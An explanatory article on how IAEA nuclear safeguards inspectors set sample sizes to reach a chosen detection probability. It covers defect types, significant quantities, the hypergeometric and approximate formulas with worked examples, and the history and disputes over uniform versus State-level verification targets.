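# How nuclear inspectors choose sample sizes to reach a set detection probability

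## What a nuclear inspector checks, and why by sampling

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called nuclear safeguards to verify that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of the material on site and declares an inventory, which IAEA inspectors compare with what they find when they visit. They can seldom measure everything, so they check a random sample of the drums, cylinders or fuel assemblies on the operator's list. The IAEA chooses a sample size that gives inspectors a known chance of detecting the loss if enough material for a bomb were missing and the records had been falsified to hide it.

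The legal basis for most of this work is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, under which every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. It reported carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

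### The declared inventory

Operators and states account for nuclear material, and the IAEA independently verifies that their accounts are correct (*Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA, 2022). The operator records each movement of material into and out of a defined area of the plant and periodically, often once a year, takes a physical inventory. This produces an itemised list. Each line is a claim, for instance that a particular numbered drum holds 20 kg of uranium at a certain enrichment (the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction).

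An item is one countable unit that an inspector can select and check, such as a drum, a fuel assembly or a cylinder of uranium gas. Powder in a hopper or solution in a tank is in bulk form, so an inspector cannot pick items from it at random until the operator puts it into containers.

Inspectors then sort the items into strata. The items in a stratum are physically and chemically similar, and their declared values come from the same accounting method, so one sampling plan and one kind of measurement suit them all. To plan the sampling, inspectors describe each stratum by the number of items, N, and the average amount of nuclear material in each item, x. The statistical part of the *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA, 1982) uses the example of a plant that makes fuel from low-enriched uranium. The plant's feed stratum has 12,000 items averaging 20 kg of uranium, and its seven strata contain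 67,730 items in total.

Measuring all 67,730 items accurately would be impractical. Each measurement means weighing the container, taking a representative sample of its contents and, in most cases, shipping that sample to a laboratory for chemical analysis. Safeguards agreements also limit inspectors' time. They oblige the IAEA to keep the number, intensity and duration of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and they cap routine effort at 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor or a sealed store. Sampling makes verification feasible. For the fuel plant in the manual, simple checks on fewer than a thousand items give a 95% chance of catching someone who empties enough containers to obtain 1,500 kg of uranium.

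Some checks cover the whole inventory. Inspectors normally go through all the sums that lead from the stratum subtotals to the plant's overall balance, and they may count every item. But a count only confirms that the right number of objects is present, so it can't detect that an operator has replaced a fuel assembly with a dummy.

### What counts as a defect

Inspectors measure missing material in significant quantities (SQ). One SQ is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in processing, so they are not critical masses. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) refers to its aim of detecting the diversion (removal from declared peaceful use) of one SQ of highly enriched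 uranium within a month, and says it told Iran in July 2025 that verification of the country's declared stock was already overdue. The goal quantity, M, is the amount whose removal a particular sampling plan must detect, usually one SQ.

At the level of the single item, inspectors look for defects. A defect is a difference between the declared and the actual content of an item that measurement error does not explain. The qualification is necessary because two honest measurements of the same drum rarely agree to the last gram. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes:

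- A gross defect is an item from which all or most of the declared material is missing.
- A partial defect is an item from which some fraction is missing while some remains.
- A bias defect is an item from which only a small fraction is missing.

If a drum is declared to hold 20 kg, an empty drum would be a gross defect, one holding 12 kg a partial defect, and one holding 19.8 kg a bias defect, provided the instruments can distinguish 19.8 kg from 20 kg. The definitions include no percentages, and in practice the boundaries depend on what each instrument can detect. Inspections therefore usually combine a quick, crude check of many items with a slow, accurate check of a few.

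A defect can be an innocent mistake, such as a miscopied figure or a misread scale. Under the IAEA manual, however, inspectors plan as if every false figure were deliberate and meant to hide a diversion. They do so because a plan that works against an intelligent adversary also works against carelessness, while the reverse is not true.

The assumption lets the inspector calculate the number of defects, d. A diverter wants as few false records as possible, since the inspector could find any of them, and so would empty items completely. Collecting M this way takes M/x items, rounded up, which is d. One stratum in the manual consists of 360 containers of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide powder averaging 0.375 kg of plutonium each, and a diverter who wanted 8 kg from it would have to empty 22 of them. The sample-size formula takes N, d and the acceptable chance of a miss, and returns the number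 of items to check.

### Two ways to hide a removal

Checking items against their records detects diversion only if the diverter has left false records. A diverter can also take material without leaving false records, and sampling cannot detect that.

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates a material balance by taking the opening inventory, adding receipts, and subtracting shipments, waste and the measured closing inventory. The result is the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock expected from the records and the stock found by measurement. The IAEA manual gives the example of an imaginary plant with perfect measurements, an opening inventory of 1,000 units, receipts of 500, shipments of 800 and a closing inventory of 700. Its MUF is 1,000 + 500 − 800 − 700 = 0.

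Now suppose that the diverter takes 100 units out of the opening inventory after the inspectors have verified it. Only 600 units remain at the end of the period, and the operator has to write something down. The manual follows three choices:

| What the operator books | Shipments | Closing inventory | Material unaccounted for | Amount hidden in false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 800 | 600 | 100 | 0 |
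| A false closing inventory | 800 | 700 | 0 | 100 |
| Some of each | 820 | 630 | 50 | 50 |

With the first choice, every item record is true, and an inspector could open every container in the plant and find it exactly as declared. The loss shows up in the material balance, and the diverter hopes it will pass for measurement error. This is unlikely to work in a plant that only stores or uses intact items, because the balance there should be exactly zero and any other figure calls for an investigation. In a bulk-handling plant, which processes loose powder, liquid or gas, measurements are uncertain and some material stays behind in pipes and filters, so a balance of exactly zero would be a surprise. Inspectors there need a statistical test of whether the material unaccounted for (MUF) is larger than measurement error can plausibly produce. The IAEA calls this route diversion into MUF, and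 notes that the chance of detecting it is low where measurement error is large.

Under the second choice, the balance closes perfectly, but some containers in the closing inventory have contents that do not match their labels. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring containers and comparing the results with the operator's figures. The IAEA calls this route diversion into D, after the difference statistic, D, which scales up the operator-minus-inspector differences found in a sample to the whole stratum or plant. Random sampling of items is a defence against this route.

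A diverter can also split the loss, as in the third row, which leaves only half of it for each test to detect. The two amounts still add up to the 100 units taken. In the manual's other examples, the diverter also understates the opening inventory and the total is again 100, so inspectors of bulk-handling plants have reason to look at both figures together.

Both tests start from the state's declaration and deal with material that inspectors can reach. A sample drawn from that declaration will not contain material the state never declared.

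### Selecting a defect and recognising it

An inspector can catch a false record only if the sample includes at least one of the defects and the check identifies it as a defect. The chance that the sample includes at least one defect is the selection probability, and the chance that a check identifies a selected defect is the identification probability, q. If the sample is certain to contain exactly one defect but the instrument identifies such a defect only 60% of the time, the chance of detection is 60%.

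The chance of selecting a false item depends on how many items the inspector picks and how many are false. The pick must be random, with the same chance for every item, or a diverter could put the false ones where the inspector is unlikely to look. The chance of identifying a selected item as false depends on the instrument and how much material is missing. In the crudest check in the manual, the inspector tips a drum to feel whether it weighs roughly what the label says. This reveals an empty drum and, according to the manual, would probably also reveal one holding less than half its recorded amount. A drum missing a tenth would pass. A larger sample does little to help, because the inspector could tip every false drum without noticing the loss.

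Tipping a drum and checking a seal for tampering are attributes tests, which have a yes-or-no answer. A variables test measures a quantity on a continuous scale, such as weight or uranium concentration. It can detect much smaller discrepancies but costs more per item. In its basic sample-size formula, the IAEA treats measurement error as negligible, so the detection probability equals the selection probability. This assumption is reasonable for empty drums but becomes less so as the missing fraction shrinks.

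Inspectors also need to decide in advance how many defects in the sample count as a detection. Under the zero-acceptance rule in the IAEA manual, one is enough. A factory buying bolts, by contrast, might accept a batch with two bad ones in a sample of a hundred. The manual's reason for the stricter rule is that any more lenient one would need a larger sample to reach the same chance of detection.

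Detection in this sense triggers further work, but it does not establish that anyone diverted anything. The manual describes several possible responses. Inspectors could check every item in the stratum and correct the records, though this is generally impossible, or they could let the operator put the data in order before another inspection. Most often, they will estimate how the discrepancy affects the material balance. They may also draw a further sample under a follow-up plan.

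### Ten drums

A store has ten drums, each declared to hold 4 kg of plutonium. A diverter who wants one significant quantity, 8 kg, empties two of them and leaves the records unchanged. If an inspector picks three drums at random and opens them, the chance that all three are full is about 47%.

Eight of the ten drums are full, so the first pick is full with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are full, and after that six of the remaining eight. The chance of missing both empty drums is

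8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 7/15, or about 47%.

This is the non-detection probability, β. Anyone who opens an empty drum will see that it is empty, so q is 1 and the detection probability equals the selection probability, 8/15 or about 53%. The underlying pattern is called the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws where nothing goes back into the pool, so each pick changes the odds for the next.

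In the same store, a weaker check lowers the chance of detection even if the sample stays the same. Of the 120 ways to choose three drums from ten, 56 include no empty drum, 56 include one, and 8 include both. If the inspector tips the drums instead of opening them, and recognises an empty one only four times in five, the chance of a miss becomes (56 + 56 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.04)/120, or about 56%. The chance of detection therefore falls from 53% to 44%.

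The zero-acceptance rule matters more. If detection required finding two empty drums, only 8 of the 120 possible samples would qualify, a chance of 1 in 15. The inspector would have to open eight drums to have at least as good a chance of detection as three drums give under the zero-acceptance rule.

If a detection probability of 53% is not enough, the inspector can raise it to 78% by opening five drums or to 93% by opening seven. Certainty requires opening nine, because the store has eight full drums and the inspector could open all of them first.

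## Setting the quantity to protect and the chance of detection

In the ten-drum store, the inspector decided how many drums to open and then worked out the chance of detection. In real planning, the IAEA first sets the goal quantity, M, and the non-detection probability, β, that it will tolerate, and then calculates how many items to check. M and β are policy choices, and they determine the workload. For the 12,000 containers of feed in the manual's fuel plant, a 95% chance of detection takes 470 checks and a 20% chance takes 36.

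M has barely changed. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is the same in the 2022 glossary as in the 1982 manual. The larger changes have been to β, particularly to whether every state should face the same value.

### From a phrase in an agreement to a calculation

Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. It directs the IAEA to keep verification cost-effective by such means as "statistical techniques and random sampling", and to concentrate on material from which weapons could readily be made, doing as little as possible elsewhere. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) cites both provisions when it explains how inspectors' effort is set.

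The model text defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. It gives no figures, so an inspector in 1972 had a mandate to sample but no agreed way to tell whether a sample was large enough. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the job of supplying the figures went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. Over several years, the panel identified four terms that needed numbers: significant quantities, timely detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The risk of detection is the same quantity as 1 − β, and one significant quantity became the usual value of M.

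For uranium enriched to less than 20%, a significant quantity is the amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment, that is 1,500 kg of uranium, which is the goal quantity in the manual's fuel-plant example. If a bomb actually required less, a diverter would need to falsify fewer items, and inspectors would have to check more items to keep the same chance of detection.

Part F of the *Safeguards Technical Manual* turned the choice of sample size into a calculation. Volume 1 (1977) explained probability, measurement error and the uncertainty of a plant's material balance. Volume 2 covered planning an inspection, working on site and analysing the results. Both gave inspectors step-by-step instructions for reaching a sample size but said little about the underlying assumptions, so it was hard to recognise a case that the instructions did not fit, as the introduction to Volume 3 acknowledges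 (IAEA, 1982). J. L. Jaech of Exxon Nuclear and R. Avenhaus of the German armed forces' university in Munich produced Volume 3, which replaced the instructions with equations and their derivations. The IAEA hoped that inspectors would then misapply the techniques less often.

The equations were laborious to solve by hand, so the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest Laboratory wrote INSPECT, a package of five computer programs. Wincek and Mullen (1979) explain how to use it in a report of the same name. The user described the plant's stock and the measurement methods of both operator and inspector, then entered the acceptable false-alarm rate, the acceptable β and M. The programs returned sample sizes and the chance that the whole plan would miss a diversion of M. They assumed that the diverter had chosen the best available strategy, which could be emptying a few items, taking a little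 from many, or disguising the loss as measurement error. Within the model, a plan with a 95% chance of detecting diversion by that strategy would have at least the same chance against any other.

According to a laboratory paper from about 1980, also titled *INSPECT*, the IAEA installed the programs on its computer in Vienna and sent inspectors instructions for requesting a sampling plan before a visit or an evaluation after it. By then the agency had applied the programs to several fuel fabrication plants. In a study of a low-enriched uranium plant, analysts also used them to measure how seven parameters, including the goal quantity, the false alarm probability and the size of the plant, affected the efficiency and effectiveness of safeguards.

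An inspector who ran short of time and checked fewer items than planned could not enter the smaller sample size into INSPECT to find the chance of detection it had given. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers from the IAEA and three American institutions, addresses this problem with a simulation. It uses typical inspection data, including the number of measurements of each kind and realistic measurement errors, to estimate the chance of detecting diversions of up to two significant quantities.

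### One set of criteria for every state

INSPECT accepted whatever β the user entered. In the late 1980s the IAEA began to set the value centrally. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore recalls that Jon Jennekens, who became head of the safeguards department in 1987, saw a need for more consistency around the world and set up a project to write common criteria. Larrimore was its technical secretary. The work took three years, and the IAEA formalised the Safeguards Criteria in 1991.

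For each type of facility, the criteria specified which checks inspectors should make, how often and how intensively, according to the type and quantity of material present. Inspectors at similar plants in different countries now worked to the same targets. The IAEA also used the criteria to evaluate their inspections, so its results were comparable between countries.

The criteria disregarded differences between states on purpose. Their premise is that the IAEA cannot rule out that a state has the skills and plants to turn diverted material into a weapon. What then matters is how long the conversion would take, which depends on the material. The IAEA's estimates of that time lie behind the timeliness goals, the periods within which inspectors should detect a sudden diversion:

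| Material | Estimated time to convert into weapon components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

The criteria set the chance of detection at 20%, 50% or 90%. The 2022 glossary lists the same figures as common verification levels, labelled low, medium and high. A verification level is the value of 1 − β used in the sample-size formula. An inspection's actual chance of detection is lower when the instrument is imperfect.

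### When a 20% chance is enough

The worked example in the 1982 manual has a one-in-20 chance of missing a loss. The chance is one in ten for a plan at the 90% level and four in five for a plan at the 20% level. The example's 95% detection probability is a textbook value that the user can change, whereas the three levels govern work in the field, and the highest of them is close to 95%. The standard therefore did not fall from 95% to 20%. Still, inspectors need some justification for using a 20% plan, since it will usually fail to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb.

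According to the IAEA's 2014 document, the level of detection probability depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. The purpose may be to verify the periodic physical inventory, to check material in transit between plants, or to look for a sudden diversion between inventories. Inspectors use the higher probabilities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA calls direct-use material. The glossary's example of the middle level is fresh reactor fuel, which inspectors might count and then check with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects.

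Part of the reason is the legal duty to concentrate effort on weapon-usable material. Time also matters, because someone who removes low-enriched uranium still has to enrich it, which gives the IAEA months to notice the loss or the enrichment. A thief with plutonium metal may need only ten days to turn it into weapon components.

Repeated inspections also raise the chance of detection, because each level applies to a single inspection. If a false record stays in place and every visit draws a fresh sample, three visits at 20% give a 49% chance of catching it, and twelve give 93%. Repetition helps little where the material is quick to convert, since the diverter may have finished before the second visit.

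A low chance of detection may also deter diversion, because a government that fears exposure might not accept a one-in-five risk of it. The IAEA expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect, but describes the effect as essentially impossible to quantify, so a planner can't use deterrence to decide whether 20% is enough or 30% would be better.

### Adjusting the level to the state

The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 exposed a limit of the criteria, which set targets for checking declared material. In response, the IAEA drew up the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement approved in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Where a state has accepted it, the IAEA can look for undeclared activity across the whole country. If it finds no sign of undeclared activity or diversion, it may draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's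 nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

That conclusion made it possible to relax some checks. Spent reactor fuel cannot be used in a bomb until someone separates the plutonium from it. If the IAEA is confident that a state has no hidden plant for doing so, failing to notice the removal of a few fuel assemblies is less dangerous. Under integrated safeguards, whose framework went to the IAEA's governing board in 2002, inspectors could inspect some facilities less often and less intensively than the criteria required. They also made more use of remote monitoring and of visits on unpredictable dates. By 2014 the IAEA had individual approaches of this kind in place for 53 states.

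At first these approaches adapted a standard model for each type of facility. The IAEA has since moved to State-level approaches, which start from the country. Analysts map the technically feasible routes by which the state could acquire one significant quantity of weapon-usable material. They set an objective for detecting each step on each route, rank the objectives and choose checks to meet them. An objective can include a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The inspector then works from an annual plan for that state. M is still one significant quantity, but β can differ between two states that hold the same material.

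The 2014 document gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. To obtain plutonium secretly, the state might divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the reactor and reprocess them at another hidden site. The IAEA could detect any of the four steps. If it had a 50% chance of detecting each step, and the chances were independent, the state would go undetected one time in 16.

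The trouble with this reasoning is that two of the four chances have no sampling formula, since no declaration lists hidden workshops. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* infers from IAEA presentations that the targets for such steps would specify how often analysts do particular studies and, where possible, how often inspectors visit. These frequencies measure effort, so they can't be multiplied by a detection probability. A planner who lowers the level at the conversion plant because other steps are under watch is relying partly on judgement.

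### The dispute over equal treatment

Uniform targets appeal to a state under inspection because it knows that a neighbour with the same kind of plant faces the same checks, and IAEA officials don't have to judge either country. They also give outsiders a standard for judging inspections. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the criteria as a way to set uniform and non-discriminatory parameters (FDD, 2017). It also observes that the IAEA's annual implementation report had been giving less and less technical information on whether inspections met their goals.

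The argument for State-specific targets is that the same checks don't protect equally well in every country. Spent fuel is a more pressing concern in a country that can reprocess it than in one that can't, yet the criteria prescribe the same effort in both. Larrimore reports that treaty members with large nuclear programmes felt they were over-inspected. Over the five years before the 2014 document, the IAEA also applied safeguards to 14% more nuclear material and to 136 additional facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in resources. Larrimore disputes that the criteria were inflexible, but he accepts that they suited states that meant to keep their obligations and were not enough for Iraq, North Korea or Iran.

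IAEA (2013), the report that set out the State-level plan, lists non-discrimination among its principles. This did not settle the matter. Member states raised questions at the board's September meetings, and the IAEA held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014 before issuing its supplementary document. The answers in that document indicate what the states were worried about:

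- On whether the plan would create new obligations, the IAEA replied that it would work within existing agreements and adjust only the frequency and intensity of measures already in them.
- On political bias, it replied that it would use a closed list of six factual considerations, including the state's fuel cycle, the quality of its accounting system and its cooperation with inspectors. The mapping of routes would cover what a state could do and make no judgement about what it intended.
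- On whether relief for some states would mean more inspections for others, it replied that it aimed to optimise effort within each state and would not shift effort between groups.
- On equal treatment, it promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and committee review of every new approach.

Larrimore describes the underlying principle as "differentiation without discrimination", a phrase IAEA planners had adopted some years earlier. It allows two states to face different chances of detection if the same method produced both. This is probably a better idea of fairness than identical percentages, but it requires states to take more on trust. The IAEA keeps its approach for each country internal, so a government can't compare its targets with its neighbour's. Cooperation is also hard to score without some judgement, even when nobody disputes the facts.

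Another objection is that states that have earned the broader conclusion face the lightest checks on declared material, so a government that decided to cheat after years of good conduct would benefit from its record. To guard against this, the IAEA reconsiders the conclusion every year, using all the information it holds about the state. How well this works depends on how quickly a change of policy would leave traces outside the declared inventory.

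Numerical performance targets could meet some of these objections, because they would let the IAEA show what chance of detection it was aiming for and whether it had achieved that. *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* calls them essential to the State-level system for this reason, and asks how the IAEA can allocate resources in ways that states accept as objective. It took time to develop a way to derive the frequency and intensity of verification from these targets, and IAEA (2018), a research and development plan, still listed this ability among the safeguards department's 15 highest priorities.

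The older system is still in use. Under the 2014 plan, the IAEA still works mainly from the criteria at declared facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states without the broader conclusion. Larrimore noted in 2023 that the criteria were still being used, for example in the few states whose agreements cover only specified items. The one-month goal in the IAEA's 2026 report on Iran also matches the one in the criteria.

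## How many items to check when whole items may be missing

Once the IAEA has chosen M and β, the inspector takes the number of items, N, and their average content, x, from the operator's list. M and x determine the number of defects, d. The inspector then needs the smallest sample, n, whose chance of missing all d defects is at most β.

The calculation is simplest when the diverter empties whole items and the inspector's check always recognises an empty one. The inspector then misses the diversion only if the sample happens to contain no emptied items. The calculation also assumes that the inspector tests each selected item separately, by comparing it with its own record. The IAEA's sampling plans currently make the same assumption, as Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) point out in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*.

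### The chance of drawing no defect

In the ten-drum store, 56 of the 120 possible samples contained no empty drum, so the chance of a miss was 56/120. The same count works for any stratum. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − d, n) of them consist entirely of sound items. In a random draw every sample is equally likely, so the condition on n is

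C(N − d, n) / C(N, n) = β

This is the hypergeometric distribution again, and the IAEA manual starts from it. The left-hand side, written out pick by pick, is a product of n fractions, which is tedious to calculate when n is in the hundreds. Going through the false items one by one, instead of the picks, gives a shorter product.

Suppose that the inspector has already chosen the n items and that the diverter, who doesn't know which they are, now empties d items one after another. The first escapes if it is among the N − n items that the inspector left out, which has a chance of (N − n)/N. If it does escape, N − n − 1 of the remaining N − 1 items are still safe for the diverter, and so on. The chance that all d escape is

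β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

For three checks and two empty drums in a store of ten, the chance of missing both empty drums is 7/10 × 6/9 = 7/15, the same 47% as before. The product has one fraction for each defect, so the calculation for the 12,000 containers of feed in the manual's fuel plant takes 75 fractions instead of several hundred.

### From the chance of a miss to a sample size

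The product can't be rearranged to give the sample size, n. A computer can instead try one sample size after another until the chance of a miss falls to β. Wendelberger does this for nuclear stores of up to 15,000 items in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*. Inspectors in 1982 needed a formula they could work out on a pocket calculator, and the IAEA still uses the one they had.

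The IAEA formula follows if all d fractions are taken to be equal to the first one, (N − n)/N. The product then becomes (1 − n/N)^d = β, and so

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

with the result rounded up to a whole item. Every fraction after the first is in fact slightly smaller, because each item the diverter has emptied uses up one of the safe places. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a miss and leads to a sample that is, if anything, too large. An inspector who relies on it may do a little unnecessary work but will not fall short of the intended detection probability, as long as the value of d is right.

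Taking the middle fraction as typical, instead of the first, gives a better estimate. The number of items left at that point is N − (d − 1)/2, and the same algebra leads to the closer approximation in the manual:

n = 0.5(1 − β^(1/d))(2N − d + 1)

The two formulas give nearly the same sample size for the feed stratum, which has 12,000 containers averaging 20 kg of uranium. The goal quantity is 1,500 kg, so d = 1,500/20 = 75. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05 and β^(1/75) is about 0.9608. The IAEA formula gives 12,000 × 0.03916 = 469.87, which rounds up to 470 containers. The closer approximation gives 468.4, which rounds up to 469, the exact answer.

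The gap between the two formulas stays small however large the store is. Before rounding, it equals (1 − β^(1/d))(d − 1)/2, which is always less than half of −ln β, where ln is the natural logarithm. That limit is about 1.2 items at a 90% chance of detection and 1.5 at 95%.

In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr tested the IAEA formula against the exact hypergeometric calculation as part of the agency's review of its statistical methods. In all the cases relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation gave a sample that was the same size or up to three items smaller. They consider the exact method only slightly harder to apply, and find it appealing when each sample is expensive. Saving three checks would matter to an inspector who planned to send six samples to a laboratory, but hardly to one who is tipping 470 drums.

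The same basic formula appears outside the agency's own documents. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann call it the usual first step and build on it with a scheme for making more sensitive measurements on smaller samples.

The manual advises more care when the formula is used to assess an unfinished inspection. An inspector who runs out of time may want to know what chance of detection the completed checks gave, and can find it by entering the actual n and solving for β. The simple formula can be badly wrong here if a large share of the items would have to be false. Take a store of 20 drums in which a diverter would have to empty ten. After five checks, the IAEA formula gives a 5.6% chance of a miss, the closer approximation gives 2.0%, and the true figure is 1.6%, so the simple formula understates the chance of detection. When n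 is greater than N − d, a miss is impossible because there are not enough sound items to fill the sample, so no plan of this kind needs more than N − d + 1 checks.

### A third of a container

The manual's other example is the stratum of 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder, averaging 0.375 kg of plutonium each. With M at 8 kg, M/x is 21.33. The manual uses this value in the formula without rounding it and gets 360 × (1 − 0.05^(1/21.33)) = 47.16, so the inspector checks 48 containers.

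The 2022 IAEA glossary rounds the number of defects up to a whole number before applying the formula. Twenty-one containers hold only 7.875 kg, so the diverter has to open a twenty-second. With d = 22 the formula gives 45.83, so the inspector checks 46. This sample is smaller than the one for 21.33 defects because an inspector is more likely to find at least one defect when there are more of them. The exact answer for 22 defects is 45.

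Rounding up is justified if the diverter empties all 22 containers. But the diverter needs only 0.125 kg from the last one, a third of its contents, and a crude check might miss that loss. The inspector could then recognise only 21 defects. A sample of 46 would include at least one of them with a probability of 94.8%, just under the target, while the older sample of 48 would still exceed it. Rounding up can therefore make the sample slightly too small, though the difference is trivial here.

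The right way to round a fractional number of defects depends on where the fraction comes from. US Department of Energy rules for physical inventories set the target as a percentage of false items instead of a quantity of material. For 78 items and a target of 3%, that means 2.34 defects, and there is no quantity of material to use in deciding whether to plan for two or three. Wendelberger shows that putting 2.34 directly into the hypergeometric equation gives a sample of 56. Assuming two defects 66% of the time and three defects 34% of the time keeps the average at 2.34 and gives a sample of 58. Rounding up to three, as the IAEA does, would give a sample of 49, which is too small to meet the percentage target.

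In a later paper with the same title, Wendelberger (2022) warns that the approximations used in nuclear audits can produce samples that are too small or too large. The IAEA formula itself errs only by making samples too large, so a sample that is too small must come from the number entered for d.

For the powder stratum, with d = 22, the required sample depends on the detection probability as follows:

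| Chance of detection | IAEA formula | Exact sample size | Share of containers checked under the IAEA formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46 | 45 | 13% |
| 90% | 36 | 35 | 10% |
| 50% | 12 | 11 | 3% |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 1% |

The closer approximation agrees with the exact size in every row. The last three rows are the IAEA's high, medium and low verification levels, so a policy of high rather than low verification means opening 36 containers instead of 4.

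Each extra percentage point of detection probability takes more checks than the one before it. Eight further checks raise the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, but going from 50% to 90% takes another 24. Reaching 99% would take 68 checks in all, almost twice as many as for 90%. Certainty would take 339, because a diverter could leave 338 of the stratum's containers full.

### Checks per goal quantity

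A rough estimate of n needs neither d nor the number of items. When d is fairly large, β^(1/d) is close to 1 + (ln β)/d. Substituting this into the IAEA formula, and M/x for d, gives

n ≈ −ln β × (N × x)/M

N × x is the total amount of material in the stratum, so (N × x)/M is the number of goal quantities present. For a 90% chance of detection, −ln β is 2.3, so the inspector needs to check about 2.3 items for every goal quantity. The figure is 3.0 for a 95% chance, 0.7 for 50% and 0.22 for 20%.

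The feed stratum contains 240,000 kg of uranium, or 160 goal quantities. For a 95% detection probability, the rule gives about 479 checks, compared with 470 from the full formula. The powder stratum contains 135 kg of plutonium, or just under 17 goal quantities. For the four detection probabilities in the table, the rule gives 51, 39, 12 and 4 checks.

The rule works because, if all items hold the same amount, a diverter who wants 1% of the material has to empty 1% of the items. The chance that a randomly picked item is a defect therefore equals M's share of the stock, however the operator has packaged it. To have a 90% chance of containing a defect, a sample must be large enough to contain about 2.3 defects on average. When defects are rare, about one in ten samples of that size contains none.

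If the operator of the fuel plant repacked the feed into 24,000 containers of 10 kg, the diverter would have to empty 150 of them instead of 75, and the required sample would go from 470 to 475. In the manual, another stratum in that plant has 47,760 items averaging 5 kg, almost four times as many items as the feed stratum but nearly the same amount of uranium. Its required sample is also 475 items.

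Adding material, by contrast, increases the number of items an inspectorate with a fixed M must check, roughly in proportion to the stock. If the powder store grew to 720 containers with the same average content, the diverter would still need only 22 of them, but the total would be twice as large. The sample for a 90% chance of detection would therefore double from 36 to 72.

This is the main difference from a plan based on a percentage of defects, which is more familiar from factory quality control. Under the US rules that Wendelberger describes, inventory takers must be 95% confident that no more than 3% of items are false in the most sensitive category of material, 5% in the next and 10% in the two lowest. As the store grows, the samples level off at 99, 59 and 29 items, even for a store of ten million. They don't need to be larger because the number of false items the plan is designed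 to catch grows with the store.

For 12,000 items, the strictest of these plans calls for 98 checks. In the feed stratum, this would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting the loss if 360 containers were empty, with 7,200 kg of uranium missing, or almost five goal quantities. If a diverter emptied only the 75 needed for one goal quantity, the chance of detection would be about 46%. The percentage plan is suited to showing that the records as a whole are in good order, but it gives no fixed protection against the loss of a particular amount.

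The rule of thumb gives too large a sample when each item holds a large part of the goal quantity. At a 90% chance of detection, it exceeds the IAEA formula by about 5% with 22 defects, 12% with ten and 68% with two. The ten-drum store contains five significant quantities, so the rule gives 11.5 checks, which is more than the number of drums, although seven are enough.

The number of items to check depends heavily on how much material each item holds. If one item contains the whole goal quantity, the diverter has to empty only one, and the chance that a sample of n items out of N includes it is n/N. A 90% chance of detection then requires the inspector to check 90% of the items, so sampling saves little work.

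### When the items are not equal

All these results assume that every item in the stratum holds the same amount, as the IAEA glossary states alongside the formula. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, call this assumption "generally invalid to some extent". Both worked at the IAEA, and Jaech had helped write the 1982 manual.

When containers hold different amounts of material, a diverter can read the labels and choose the fullest ones. They can then collect M from fewer containers, so a random sample is less likely to include a defect. An inspector who calculates d from the average content will overestimate the number of defects and check too few containers.

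Suppose half of the 360 powder containers hold 0.25 kg of plutonium and half hold 0.5 kg. The average is still 0.375 kg, so the standard calculation gives the same 22 defects and the same 46 checks for a 95% chance of detection. But a diverter can get 8 kg by emptying 16 of the fuller containers. The chance that 46 random checks include at least one of those 16 is only 89%.

The inspector can restore the 95% detection probability in two ways. One is to plan for 16 defects and draw from the whole stratum as before, which takes 62 checks. The other is to sort the containers into two strata by content and apply the IAEA formula to each, which takes 31 checks for the fuller containers and 17 for the others, a total of 48. Sorting takes fewer checks because it directs more of them to the containers that a diverter would prefer. The manual shows that the overall protection holds even if the diverter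 splits the loss between strata. The smaller total is a strong practical reason to group items by content as well as by type.

This is the simplest pattern that Jaech and Donoho consider, with contents clustered tightly around a few values. They then turn to more general patterns, where contents spread out and the stratum has no obvious dividing point. For these, they derive adjusted sample sizes from a specific diversion strategy and plot how the sample size depends on the mean content and the scatter around it.

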